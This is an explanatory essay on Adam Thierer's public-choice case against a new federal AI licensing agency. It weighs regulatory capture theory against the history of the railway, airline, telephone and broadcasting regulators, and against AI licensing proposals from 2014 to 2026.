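# Adam Thierer's public-choice case against a new federal AI agency

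## Who Adam Thierer is and what public choice theory says about regulators

Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, argues that the United States should not create a federal agency to license or regulate artificial intelligence. He expects such an agency to end up protecting the largest AI companies from competition, as he believes older federal regulators protected the industries they oversaw. His reasoning comes from public choice theory, which uses the tools of economics to study politics and assumes that officials and voters pursue their own interests, as people in markets do.

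Thierer has written about policy for the digital economy since 1991. He was a fellow in economic policy at the conservative Heritage Foundation, directed telecommunications studies at the libertarian Cato Institute, and was president of the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a technology policy think tank. According to the R Street Institute's profile *Adam Thierer*, he then spent 12 years at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University before joining R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, in 2022. His time at George Mason is relevant because scholars there did much to build public choice theory. He has since come to work mostly on AI, and his running list of writings and talks on the subject had passed a hundred entries by April 2025. He was still arguing against a new federal AI agency in September 2026, when he and Nicholas Thielman attacked a bill for a cabinet-level Department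 of Artificial Intelligence in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026).

### From the public interest to rents

Thierer set out the theory at length in *A History of Cronyism and Capture in the Information Technology Sector*, a Mercatus working paper with his colleague Brent Skorup (Thierer and Skorup 2013). The paper starts with the older "public interest" view of regulation. On that view, markets sometimes fail, as when a monopolist overcharges or a telephone company leaves remote farms without a line. Lawmakers and regulators see the failure, want to correct it and know how. Most scholars held some version of this belief in the first half of the twentieth century, and economists of the Chicago and public choice schools began to challenge it in the 1960s.

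Public choice theory assumes that government officials are as self-interested, and as liable to error, as the people they regulate. James Buchanan, who won the Nobel prize in economics, called the approach "politics without romance". A legislator wants to be re-elected, and an agency head may want a bigger budget or a good job afterwards. Neither has to be corrupt for these motives to affect their decisions, so governments can fail just as markets can.

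The theory's central term is "rent", which here means the above-normal profit of a privileged firm. Rent-seeking is working to win such profits through government favour instead of through better or cheaper products. Anne Krueger's 1974 article, which named the practice, dealt with import licences. When a government hands out a limited number, traders spend money competing for them, and that spending produces nothing. Gordon Tullock, who founded the school with Buchanan, thought the loss of talent did more harm than the direct cost, since he saw Washington's lobbyists as intelligent and energetic people who could have been making something.

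The legal scholar Fred McChesney looked at the same trade from the politicians' side. In rent extraction, politicians use threats or favours to obtain payments or concessions from firms. For example, a committee chair might propose a damaging tax, then drop it after the industry makes campaign contributions. McChesney described such politicians as "paid not to legislate". The idea is plausible but hard to test, since a bill that passes and a bill that dies can both count as evidence for it.

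### Why the industry tends to win

The best-known article in this literature is Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation*, which came from Chicago in 1971. Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. The state has the power to coerce, which no private firm has. An industry may want that power for four purposes: to collect a subsidy, control who enters the business, hold back substitute products (or promote complementary ones), and fix prices.

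According to Stigler, cash is usually not the best of the four, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which raised the national bill for petroleum products by $5 billion a year or more. By his figures, the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but existing refiners would have had to split the cash with every new refiner. From this he hypothesized that any industry with enough political power to use the state will try to control entry.

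He also gave an example of an industry using regulation against a substitute. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, to payloads of 7,000 pounds. Trucks that served only one station could carry 14,000. Economists call this tactic "raising rivals' costs," which means supporting a rule because it burdens competitors more than oneself.

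As ProMarket (2021) noted, Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson to explain why a democracy would put up with this when consumers far outnumber refiners and railways. Olson had argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that groups form readily where benefits are concentrated, while people who each bear a small part of the cost have little reason to organise against them.

Suppose a rule costs each of 300 million people $1 a year, and the whole $300 million goes to five firms, $60 million apiece. Hardly any citizen will learn that the rule exists, work out what it costs and write to a representative just to save a dollar. But each firm could spend $10 million a year on lawyers and lobbyists to keep the rule and still come out $50 million ahead. Five firms can also meet and notice who isn't contributing, which 300 million people can't do. And each citizen would benefit from repeal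 whether or not they had helped to win it. So the legislator hears almost entirely from the firms, although both sides have the same sum at stake. If all five firms spend their $10 million, $50 million worth of skilled work goes into defending the rule each year.

Stigler also described the incentives legislators face. A representative who refuses favours to ten large industries can expect all ten to look for a more obliging successor, and the voters who gain a little from each refusal do not form a party to support the representative.

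This leads to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve a special interest, usually the industry it regulates, instead of the public. Capture can happen with less lobbying than in the example. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter put in charge of airline regulation in 1977, described how commissioners answer for an industry's performance and so worry about the health of the companies that provide the service. In time, he said, they come to treat the companies' interest and the public's as the same.

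Stigler's evidence was weaker than the article's fame suggests. He looked at when American states first licensed each of 11 occupations, expecting larger and more urban occupations to organise sooner and get their licences earlier. Nine of the 22 coefficients were statistically significant, all with the predicted sign, but Stigler conceded that the results were "not robust". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, add that the same pattern would appear if states had licensed occupations wherever the public most needed protection. They also note that within about a decade of the article, the federal government had deregulated airlines and trucking and imposed consumer and environmental rules that industry opposed. The deregulation is hard to reconcile with a theory that industries hold on to their entry barriers. Sam Peltzman's 1976 revision is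 easier to defend. In his version, a regulator balances producers against consumers to get the most political support, so no single industry gets everything it wants.

### The authorities on the left

Thierer has gone to some trouble to show that suspicion of regulators is older and more widespread than public choice's reputation as a free-market doctrine suggests. In December 2010, on the group blog Technology Liberation Front, he began collecting quotations about regulatory capture, and the collection has grown to more than thirty passages. It opens with Woodrow Wilson, who warned in 1913 that if government told big businessmen how to run their business, they would have to capture the government. It includes the free-market economists Stigler and Milton Friedman, but also the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Tim Wu, and Kahn, who called himself a liberal Democrat. It also includes the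 consumer advocates Mark Green and Ralph Nader, who complained in 1973 of the regular exchange of staff between agencies and industry.

The collection is good evidence that people who disagree about most things agree that capture happens. It is weak evidence of how often, because Thierer looked for writers who had found it. They did not all draw his conclusion. Woodrow Wilson, one of those included, signed the law creating the Federal Trade Commission in 1914. The left-wing journalist Thomas Frank, another, wrote about businesses that dislike being regulated and therefore sabotage, defund or hijack the agencies. This is nearly the reverse of Stigler's account, in which an industry seeks out and acquires a regulator. The natural remedy for the problem Frank describes is a stronger agency. Perhaps the fairest passage is from the economist A. C. Pigou, who wrote in 1920 that it is no use comparing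 imperfect private enterprise with the best arrangement economists can imagine, since no public authority will achieve it. The same caution applies to comparing a real agency with an ideal market.

### Wilson's objection

Thierer acknowledged in the same post that capture theory "cannot explain all regulatory policies or developments", though he found that it fits with "dismaying regularity". He and Skorup repeated the concession in 2013 and put the main objection in a footnote.

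James Q. Wilson, a Harvard political scientist, edited a 1980 book of case studies on nine regulatory programmes. According to DeLong's *Models of Regulation* (1982), Wilson found capture theory much too simple and thought a single explanation of regulatory politics about as helpful as a single explanation of disease. In his account, the politics of a policy depends on who bears its costs and who gets its benefits.

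| Who pays | Who gains | Wilson's term | Who has reason to organise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people, a little each | A small group | Client politics | The gainers |
| A small group | Many people, a little each | Entrepreneurial politics | The payers, unless someone rouses the public |
| A small group | Another small group | Interest-group politics | Both sides |
| Many people | Many people | Majoritarian politics | Neither side especially |

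Capture belongs to client politics. In the reverse of the invented example, a rule costs five firms $60 million each and gives 300 million people a dollar's worth of cleaner air each. On Olson's reasoning the firms should block such a rule every time, but the environmental laws of the 1970s show that they don't always succeed. Wilson's explanation was that some people enter politics for a cause, and that a campaigner or an ambitious senator can mobilise a public that would never have organised itself. In The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012), Paul Quirk, a former student, called this attention to motive Wilson's greatest contribution to the study of politics, but noted that the scheme ignores whether an issue divides liberals from conservatives. DeLong cites another difficulty, raised by the law professor Peter Schuck, which is that often no one knows in advance how the costs and benefits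 will fall. This is usually the case with a new technology, so both sides can claim that a proposed rule belongs in whichever category suits them.

In his case studies, Wilson was also struck by how defensive agencies were, a failing that has nothing to do with capture. An official at the Food and Drug Administration dreads approving a drug that turns out to injure people, and has much less to fear from the deaths of patients whom a delayed drug might have saved. This fear makes an agency slow with everybody, whereas capture makes it go easy on established firms. Thierer has reason to worry about both, but they are separate predictions and each needs its own evidence.

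### Permission as the thing worth capturing

Thierer's other main idea is the policy default, the rule that applies to inventors before they release anything. Thierer (2023), in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, an R Street study, describes two versions. Under permissionless innovation, people may launch new products without prior approval, and the law deals with harms as they appear. Thierer compares this to treating an innovation as innocent until proven guilty. Under the precautionary principle, as he uses the term, a new product is treated as guilty until proven innocent and has to wait until someone has shown it to be safe.

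Others use the second term more loosely. The governments that adopted the Rio Declaration in 1992 agreed only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. Many rules that don't require prior approval would satisfy that principle.

Permissionless innovation still leaves much law in place. Steve Jobs and Bill Gates needed no licence to sell a new computer or program in the 1970s and 1980s, but the common law and general consumer protection law applied to them from the start. Thierer describes computing as an industry "born free", whereas cable, satellite and wireless companies were "born in regulatory captivity" because an agency with its own rules already existed when they started.

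Both strands of Thierer's thinking bear on the requirement to get permission. When the law forbids anyone to sell without approval, approval is worth money, and it is worth more when fewer rivals have it. This is the control over entry that Stigler described. Ronald Coase made the same observation about broadcasting in 1959: when an agency awards rights worth millions to one businessman and denies them to others, it is no wonder if some applicants use whatever influence they have. A licence meant to keep dangerous products off the market is therefore also a favour that firms can compete to control. Established firms are best placed to do so because they have lawyers on staff and years of dealings with the officials concerned. If no permission were required, they would have no approval process to take over. Thierer interprets the history of the railway, airline and communications agencies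 this way, and he applied the same reasoning to the AI licensing proposals of 2023.

Industries can also seek other favours, such as legal protection. The 2023 study attributes much of the growth of American internet companies to Section 230, a 1996 provision that shields online services from liability for what their users post. The provision may well have been good policy, but it is also worth a great deal to a few very large platforms, while the people it harms are scattered and mostly unaware of one another. On Olson's reasoning, the platforms would defend it whether or not it served the public. A consistent public choice economist would be wary of anything a concentrated industry asks of Congress, including a request not to be regulated.

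## Railways, airlines, telephones and broadcasting: the agencies Thierer cites

Most of Thierer's evidence that firms take over licensing systems comes from the history of American railways, airlines, telephones and broadcasting. He contrasts these industries with computing, which never had an agency of its own.

### The railways and Olney's letter

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate railway freight rates. In December 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who was about to become attorney general, advised Charles Perkins, a railway president, against seeking the law's repeal. Olney thought it wiser "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision of the railways, although the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected the commission to lean further towards the railways'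 view as it grew older.

Thierer and Skorup reproduce the letter and count the railways among the worst examples of capture. They say the railways used the commission to run a cartel, in which companies stop competing on price, and to protect themselves from rivals. The commission later gained authority over trucking and for many years severely limited entry by new truckers.

The letter itself proves little. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the Harvard scholars who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a re-examination of the evidence for capture, point out that Olney was predicting what the commission would do. One interested lawyer's prediction doesn't show that it came true. The full letter also fits Thierer's case less well than the version he and Skorup took from a newspaper column. The column has an ellipsis where Olney described the commission "as its functions have now been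 limited by the courts". He thought the railways could live comfortably under an agency that judges had already weakened, which is a reason to worry about weak regulators rather than the powerful ones that mainly concern Thierer.

Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone who claims an industry has captured an agency must do three things. First, they must say what the public interest required, specifically enough for others to dispute it. Second, they must show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. Third, they must give evidence that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Showing that a rule turned out to be profitable isn't enough, since almost any rule leaves some firms better off. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases, but they think false diagnoses are far more common.

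### The airline board that let nobody in

The Civil Aeronautics Board had much more control over its industry. Under a 1938 law, a new airline needed a certificate from the board, which had to decide whether the public interest called for another carrier. The board also supervised fares and ordinarily made every airline on a route charge the same price for the same class of seat. In 1938 there were 16 trunk airlines, the carriers that flew the main long-distance routes. By the 1970s mergers had reduced them to ten, and the board had admitted no new ones. Thierer and Skorup rely on the historian Thomas McCraw, who thought Congress had clearly wanted a stable industry but was unsure whether it had wanted a cartel. McCraw added that none of the surviving airlines wanted deregulation.

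Airline regulation fits Stigler's theory better than any other case. Carpenter and Moss say it probably comes closest of any American example to meeting their standard. But they find proof of the third element, that the industry brought about its own protection, "elusive", because airlines could have profited from that protection for four decades without having arranged it.

The theory explains the board's end less well. By Olson's reasoning, ten airlines with a great deal to lose should have defeated millions of passengers who each had a little to gain. But in 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy's subcommittee held hearings on the board, with the future Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer on the staff. Donald Baker, a Justice Department official, testified that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion to favour the companies they supervised. Consumer advocates such as Ralph Nader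 also pushed for deregulation. Kahn, Carter's choice as chairman, then began dismantling the controls. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and passed a law in 1984 abolishing the board.

Thierer and Skorup draw the lesson that such agencies should be abolished, citing Kahn's fear that any controls left in place would spread and that special interests would capture them. But the same events show that a chairman backed by the president and Congress can get an agency to remove the protection it gives an industry. Capture is therefore reversible, though in this case only after the industry had been closed to new competitors for nearly forty years.

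### AT&T's bargain

Several public bodies helped create the American telephone monopoly. Patents protected AT&T, which grew out of Alexander Graham Bell's invention, until the 1890s. After they expired, more than 3,000 competitors appeared, and by 1907 non-Bell firms operated 51 per cent of local telephone businesses. AT&T's return on investment fell from an average of 46 per cent in the late 1800s to 8 per cent in 1906.

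Theodore Vail became AT&T's president in 1907. He wanted a single integrated network, which he called "universal service", and he accepted regulation in exchange for being allowed to build it. In the Kingsbury Commitment of December 1913, AT&T promised the government that it would stop buying independent telephone companies and would let them connect to its lines. Officials interpreted the first promise loosely, letting AT&T buy a system as long as it sold an equal number of telephones to an independent buyer.

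Suppose AT&T and a rival each had 1,000 customers in each of two towns. AT&T could buy the rival's lines in the first town and sell its own lines in the second to the rival. Each company would still have 2,000 customers, and AT&T would have kept its promise as officials understood it, but each town would have only one telephone company.

In August 1918 the federal government took over the industry as a wartime measure, and the postmaster general put Vail in charge of the telephones. The postmaster general approved roughly $50 million in rate increases, of which AT&T received about $42 million. The government also paid the company $13 million to cover losses, although Thierer and Skorup say none were evident. The Graham Act of 1921 exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved them. AT&T's monopoly then lasted about half a century.

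The evidence of intent is much better for telephones than for the railways or the airlines. AT&T's annual report for 1917 argued that combination under "proper control and regulation" would serve the public better than competing systems. When Vail worried about the wartime takeover, the president of Western Union told him the takeover was his "salvation" because the government would raise his rates.

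It is less clear what the public interest required. Rival telephone companies often did not connect their lines, so a shopkeeper might need two telephones to reach every customer. Officials had good reason to care about this, regardless of what AT&T told them, but they could have ordered the companies to connect without letting them swap territories. Thierer suggests that officials could also have pursued universal service by giving poorer households vouchers for whichever telephone company they preferred. Vouchers would have helped those households pay for a line but would not have connected the networks.

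### Broadcasting and cable

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which Congress set up in 1934, decided who could use the airwaves. Thierer's main example is DuMont, which tried to build a national television network in the 1950s. The FCC favoured local stations and limited the channels available to national networks, and DuMont failed. Viewers waited another thirty years for a fourth network, Fox. Broadcasters also lobbied for protection from cable and satellite television. In the mid-2000s radio stations lobbied to stop satellite radio, but lost.

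Thierer's last complaint is about how the FCC assigned frequencies. An economist who proposed auctions at an FCC hearing in 1959 met with ridicule, and the commission kept choosing licensees itself until it turned to auctions in the 1990s. Thierer thinks this held back wireless services for decades, though he concedes that nobody can know exactly how much sooner they would have developed.

These episodes are not equally good evidence of capture. Broadcasters plainly acted to keep out cable and satellite competitors. The DuMont story shows that a policy of favouring local stations hurt a new network, but not that the established networks obtained the policy. An earlier decision shows the risk of assuming that they did. In 1927 the FCC's predecessor, the Federal Radio Commission, refused to widen the band of frequencies for broadcasting, and writers have commonly blamed the influence of existing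 stations. David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record, and Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the 2014 book, that the evidence for capture in that decision was "essentially zero". Every major interest group, from listeners to manufacturers, had supported the refusal as a way to keep costs down and reception good.

Cable franchises provide firmer evidence, though city governments granted them, not the FCC. In the 1970s and 1980s a cable company needed a city's permission to operate, which often gave it a local monopoly. In Johnstown, Pennsylvania, the mayor and a councilman admitted in court that they had asked for and taken money from the president of a cable company that was applying for the franchise. The president went to prison. Since the officials had asked for the money, this was rent extraction as well as rent-seeking. Thierer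 and Skorup think a legal practice did more harm. Companies sold cheap shares to prominent residents, who then lobbied city officials and made a profit if the company won. The lack of competition seems to have raised prices. In the early 2000s a federal audit office found that cable rates were about 15 per cent lower where a second company had also laid wires.

### The industry without an agency

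Thierer contrasts these industries with the computer industry, which he says was "born free" of any dedicated regulator. He credits three decisions of the 1990s with extending that freedom to the internet. The Clinton administration opened the network to commercial use. Congress then passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which he says "largely ignored the internet" except for Section 230, the liability shield for online services. In 1997 the administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which said that the private sector should lead and that any government involvement should be predictable and minimal. By 2021 the digital economy accounted for 10.3 per cent of American output.

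The comparison is suggestive, but computing differed from the older industries in more than its regulation. A new software company didn't need a scarce frequency or a wire to every house, so it would have been hard to monopolise the business the way AT&T monopolised telephones. Government agencies and universities had also run the internet for years before businesses could use it. Thierer adds that Europe has heavier rules and has produced hardly any leading technology companies, but it also differs from the United States in other ways, including its capital markets and many languages. Output also doesn't measure harm, and Thierer accepts that the internet brought unforeseen privacy and security problems, some still unsolved. He doubts that regulators could have prevented them in advance without stunting the technology.

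### Wheeler's reading of the 1996 Act

In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, uses the same law to argue for active regulation. The Act let local telephone companies sell video and long-distance calls and let cable companies sell telephone service. It also told the FCC to deal with the chokepoints through which established firms could block competitors, which the commission did through more than 100 rulemakings and other actions. Wheeler concludes that technology policy needs an expert agency to watch how dominant companies behave.

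Wheeler is less positive about the results. "Scale won", he writes. Much of the old AT&T, broken up after an antitrust suit, has come back together through mergers, and local cable operators have merged into a couple of national companies. Wheeler infers that competition policy needs constant vigilance. A public choice economist could infer from the same 100 actions that regulators can't be relied on to provide it. The mergers alone don't show which inference is right, because large networks may be cheaper to run.

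Thierer and Skorup's history of cable gives some support to Wheeler. Telephone companies could sell video to about 5 per cent of American homes in 2006 and to about 33 per cent by 2010. Thierer and Skorup mainly credit the states that took franchising away from the cities after lobbying by AT&T and Verizon, but they acknowledge in a footnote that a 2007 FCC order may have sped up the change. So the FCC, which had long protected broadcasters, probably helped to open a neighbouring market. AT&T and Verizon, two very large companies, had also lobbied for open entry, which is unsurprising because they were trying to enter the market themselves.

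Thierer comes closest to a reply in his account of the Act, which he values chiefly for keeping the internet out of the old regulatory system. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “White House Overreach on AI”*, he urged Congress to build on that "winning bipartisan vision". Wheeler agrees that the Act did not address the internet, but he attributes the rise of Google and Facebook partly to open access to the networks that carried them. Regulators had secured some of that access. In 1968 the FCC's Carterfone decision ended AT&T's ban on attaching other companies' equipment to its lines, which later made it possible to plug in a modem. Internet companies needed no licence, but they reached their first customers over telephone lines that the FCC had helped to open.

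### Do these agencies predict a safety regulator?

The agencies in Thierer's histories mostly decided who could do business, and often at what price. People who favour licensing AI usually have safety regulators in mind. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) names three templates: the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft designs, the staged approval of drugs by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's accident-prevention rules. In a passage quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*, Markus Anderljung and colleagues likewise point to air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

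Aviation had one regulator for market entry and another for safety at the same time. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided whether the country needed another airline, and existing airlines could always argue that it did not. The Federal Aviation Administration decides whether an aircraft is safe, and it can approve any number of designs. Congress abolished the board and kept the safety rules. The board's record is therefore poor evidence of what a safety agency would do.

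Still, a safety test keeps a product off the market until it passes, and established firms may lobby for a test that newcomers can't afford. The economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas argued in 1987 that workplace-safety and environmental rules burdened small firms more than large ones, and called this predation. Carpenter and Moss object that Bartel and Thomas inferred a purpose from a statistical association.

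Thierer and Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, argued in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023) that every agency is prone to capture. They thought the risk was highest where an agency writes rules for a single industry, because the agency and the industry would both rather avoid disruption. They also listed the FDA among the existing agencies whose power to recall unsafe products, in their view, makes a new AI regulator unnecessary.

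A later essay, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, whose authors refer to the 2023 article as their own, is much harsher about the FDA. It says the agency approved the first beta blocker three years after Europe had it, and cites estimates that delays to such drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It also quotes a figure of 10 to 15 years to bring a drug to registration, but that covers the whole process from discovery, not just the FDA's review. Its complaint is chiefly about excessive caution, the failing that struck James Q. Wilson, rather than capture. But it adds that mainly large companies can endure the approval process, which would harm competition even if no company had sought it.

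Carpenter's own doubts about copying the FDA don't depend on capture either. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue that drug-style approval, applied simplistically, would suit advanced AI badly because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, and many parties are involved in building and using a system.

Over-caution also explains nuclear power regulation better than capture does. According to Just Security, Congress created the separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975 because the Atomic Energy Commission was both promoting and regulating the industry. Josiah Neeley, a colleague of Thierer's, complains in the R Street Institute's *A Nuclear Renaissance?* that the newer commission wouldn't count it as a failure if no plant ever opened again. An agency that served reactor builders would presumably want reactors built. Thierer's own comments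 in the R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* concern nuclear weapons, where he accepts that treaties and sanctions can help.

Industries that capture safety agencies usually do so to weaken them. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive capture" and think it is now probably much more common than the use of regulation to keep out rivals. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, critics described the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, as a rubber stamp for BP. A captured AI agency might similarly give the largest developers easy approvals. Abolishing an agency captured in this way without replacing it would give the industry the weaker regulation it wanted.

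### Degrees of capture and ways to limit it

Moss and Carpenter also deny that finding some capture justifies abolishing an agency. In the simplest version of their test, capture is weak if a rule's benefits exceed its ordinary costs plus the further loss from capture, and strong if they fall short of that total. If a rule brings $10 billion in benefits at a cost of $6 billion, then capture that wastes $1 billion still leaves the public $3 billion better off, and the sensible response is to reduce the capture. If capture wastes $5 billion, the public would be better off without the rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, although these quantities are hard to measure in practice and people will disagree about whether an agency's capture is weak or strong.

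Their book describes several ways to limit capture. Judges can strike down decisions that lack a sound basis, and a White House office already compares the costs and benefits of major rules. Agencies can give consumer groups a formal role or appoint staff to argue against the prevailing view. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared the FDA and two other public health agencies with the federal firearms bureau and found the health agencies more independent of industry, partly because they had built their own scientific expertise. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that mine safety enforcement responded to political appointees and to publicity after disasters, as well as to the mining companies.

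Expertise may be the hardest of these safeguards to provide for AI. Nolan McCarty, another contributor, shows that in a very complex industry even a well-meaning regulator has to get its information from the firms it oversees, and the firms can use that to their advantage. Splitting the work among several agencies might make the problem worse, because each would have less capacity of its own. McCarty's example was finance, but the same would apply to an AI regulator if the leading developers knew far more about their models than its staff did.

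## The argument against an AI licensing agency, 2014 to 2026

Thierer was arguing against new federal technology regulators well before ChatGPT. In September 2014 the law professor Ryan Calo proposed a Federal Robotics Commission, which would mainly have advised agencies dealing with robots for the first time. Thierer replied the same month, objecting to "precautionary principle-minded" regulation. The lawyer Andrew Tutt went further than Calo in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He doubted that criminal law and lawsuits could cope with the harm algorithms might do, and wanted a specialist agency to review the most dangerous ones before they went on sale.

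Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman (2020), in *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions*, proposed a Digital Platform Agency to oversee companies such as Google and Facebook. It would have enforced the common-law duties to take reasonable care not to harm customers and to deal fairly with businesses that depend on an essential service. Companies would have helped write codes of conduct, but the agency could have acted alone if necessary. The three dismissed talk of permissionless innovation, arguing that "no one has proposed policies that require the granting of permission to innovate". Tutt had proposed such a policy three years earlier, though for algorithms rather than platforms.

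Thierer and Trace Mitchell, then his colleague at Mercatus, answered in *No New Tech Bureaucracy*, published in RealClearPolicy. They said the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission already policed competition, and that incumbents easily capture technocratic agencies. They also doubted that the big platforms would stay dominant, since Myspace had displaced Friendster and Facebook had displaced Myspace. But their examples of one company displacing another end with Facebook and Google, the companies the new agency was meant to oversee.

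### Altman asks for a licence

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He called for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted in Wheeler 2023). The agency would also be able to withdraw licences and enforce safety standards. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar proposal. Senator Dick Durbin called it "historic" for companies to ask for regulation. The day before the hearing, Thierer had published advice on what Altman should say, and on the day itself he published an essay titled "Here Come the Code Cops".

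An industry leader asking Congress to control entry is what Stigler's theory predicts. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* called the proposal a regulatory moat and noted that OpenAI already had billions of dollars behind it. But the request doesn't reveal the motive, because an executive who sincerely thought the technology dangerous might have asked for the same thing. Later that year, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* pointed out that challengers were also asking the government to intervene. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, there was no capture to diagnose because Congress never created the agency.

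Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley took up the idea that September. Their framework would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. It also called for conflict-of-interest rules to keep the body's staff from being captured. Thierer called the framework an escalation of a "war on computation". In 2025 the two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Reason 2025), which would have required the Energy Department, rather than a new agency, to test and approve advanced models.

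The bill that Thierer and Thielman attacked in September 2026, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is far more drastic. It would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator is running and has settled its rules. In their R Street Institute essay, Thierer and Thielman point to the bill's prison sentences of up to 20 years and suggest that its real purpose may be government control of the industry. The bill seems unlikely to pass soon. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Thierer predicted in *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (R Street Institute, 2026) that the new Congress would investigate more than it legislated.

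### Chilson and Thierer's reasoning

Thierer made his main argument against a licensing agency in a June 2023 R Street Institute essay with Neil Chilson. They start from specialisation, the usual reason for creating any agency. Congress needs an agency when a problem calls for knowledge that Congress lacks and can't easily get. When problems call for different kinds of knowledge, it makes more sense to give them to different agencies.

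Chilson and Thierer's next premise is that AI is a general-purpose form of computation, used in every industry, with different risks in each. Deciding whether a program may help to drive a car takes different knowledge from deciding whether it may recommend songs. The agencies responsible for cars, medical devices and consumer fraud already employ people who know about those subjects. Chilson and Thierer accept that AI has "a common core of technical knowledge" and that collecting it in one place may have some advantage, but they think that centralizing judgements about particular uses would bring little or no benefit.

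From this they conclude that an agency with power over all uses of AI would be regulating the whole economy. They call it a "shadow legislator", because it would replace Congress and parts of dozens of agencies. Thierer has elsewhere appealed to the precedent that "America did not have a Federal Internet Agency or National Software Bureau", a line repeated in R Street Institute's *We absolutely do not need an FDA for AI*.

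They also expect regulatory capture to be most likely when an agency regulates a single industry. The companies that help write the first rules would gain by raising their rivals' costs, and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify, would probably lose. The public might then be worse off than with no dedicated agency.

Chilson and Thierer also support the expertise premise by citing 2.1 million civilian federal workers and more than 430 departments. These figures measure the government's size, not whether anyone in it can tell if a new model would help an amateur make a weapon. Their doubts about compulsory audits are more persuasive, and apply equally to licensing. An auditor has to weigh privacy against accuracy or safety, and no scientific test settles the balance. Developers also update their systems weekly or even daily. A licensing agency would have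 to decide which updates needed new approval, and a developer could be selling an outdated version while waiting.

### Two objections and two agencies

The expertise objection is strongest against an agency that covers every use of AI. Such an agency would duplicate the work of bank examiners and drug reviewers. But by Chilson and Thierer's own account, it would be harder to capture than a single-industry regulator. Hospitals, banks, carmakers and software companies would all lobby it, and they would often want opposite things.

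With a narrow agency, the main worry becomes capture. In a passage that the AI Now Institute quotes, Markus Anderljung and colleagues discuss requiring a licence to widely deploy a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, and possibly to develop one. Such a regulator would mostly need the technical core that Chilson and Thierer admit is shared, and would have no reason to rule on song recommendations. The risk of capture arises because it would deal regularly with the same few companies, which would be better informed than the regulator.

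The two objections therefore work best as a dilemma. Congress can create either a broad agency that duplicates others or a narrow one that its industry may capture. The argument is legitimate, but it makes the case against a frontier regulator depend almost entirely on how likely and how harmful capture would be, and the railway and airline histories aren't enough to determine that.

Both objections could apply to a single agency in two ways. Congress might combine the designs, as Blumenthal and Hawley did by putting facial recognition under the same body as the largest general-purpose models. Or a narrow agency might grow, as the Interstate Commerce Commission did when it began regulating trucks as well as railways. An AI regulator that began with frontier models could later claim authority over the products built on them, and the companies that had captured it would then influence those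 markets too. Chilson and Thierer don't make this argument, but it would strengthen their case.

The courts would somewhat constrain an agency that acted as a shadow legislator. The AI Now Institute, which wants strong regulation, notes that the Supreme Court has held since 2022 that agencies need clear authority from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. In 2024 the court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. The institute advises Congress to expressly empower a new agency to interpret ambiguities and resolve major questions. If Congress did so, the agency would come closer to the one Chilson and Thierer fear.

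### What a licence would cost

A licensing rule can raise rivals' costs because a fixed expense takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Suppose that getting and keeping a licence costs $10 million a year in testing, paperwork and lawyers, whatever the developer's size. A company with revenues of $10 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of them on the licence, while one with revenues of $20 million would spend half. The larger company might support the rule for this reason alone, since it might drive out a competitor. Thierer quoted a remark that makes the same point, "paperwork favors the powerful", in congressional testimony in September 2025.

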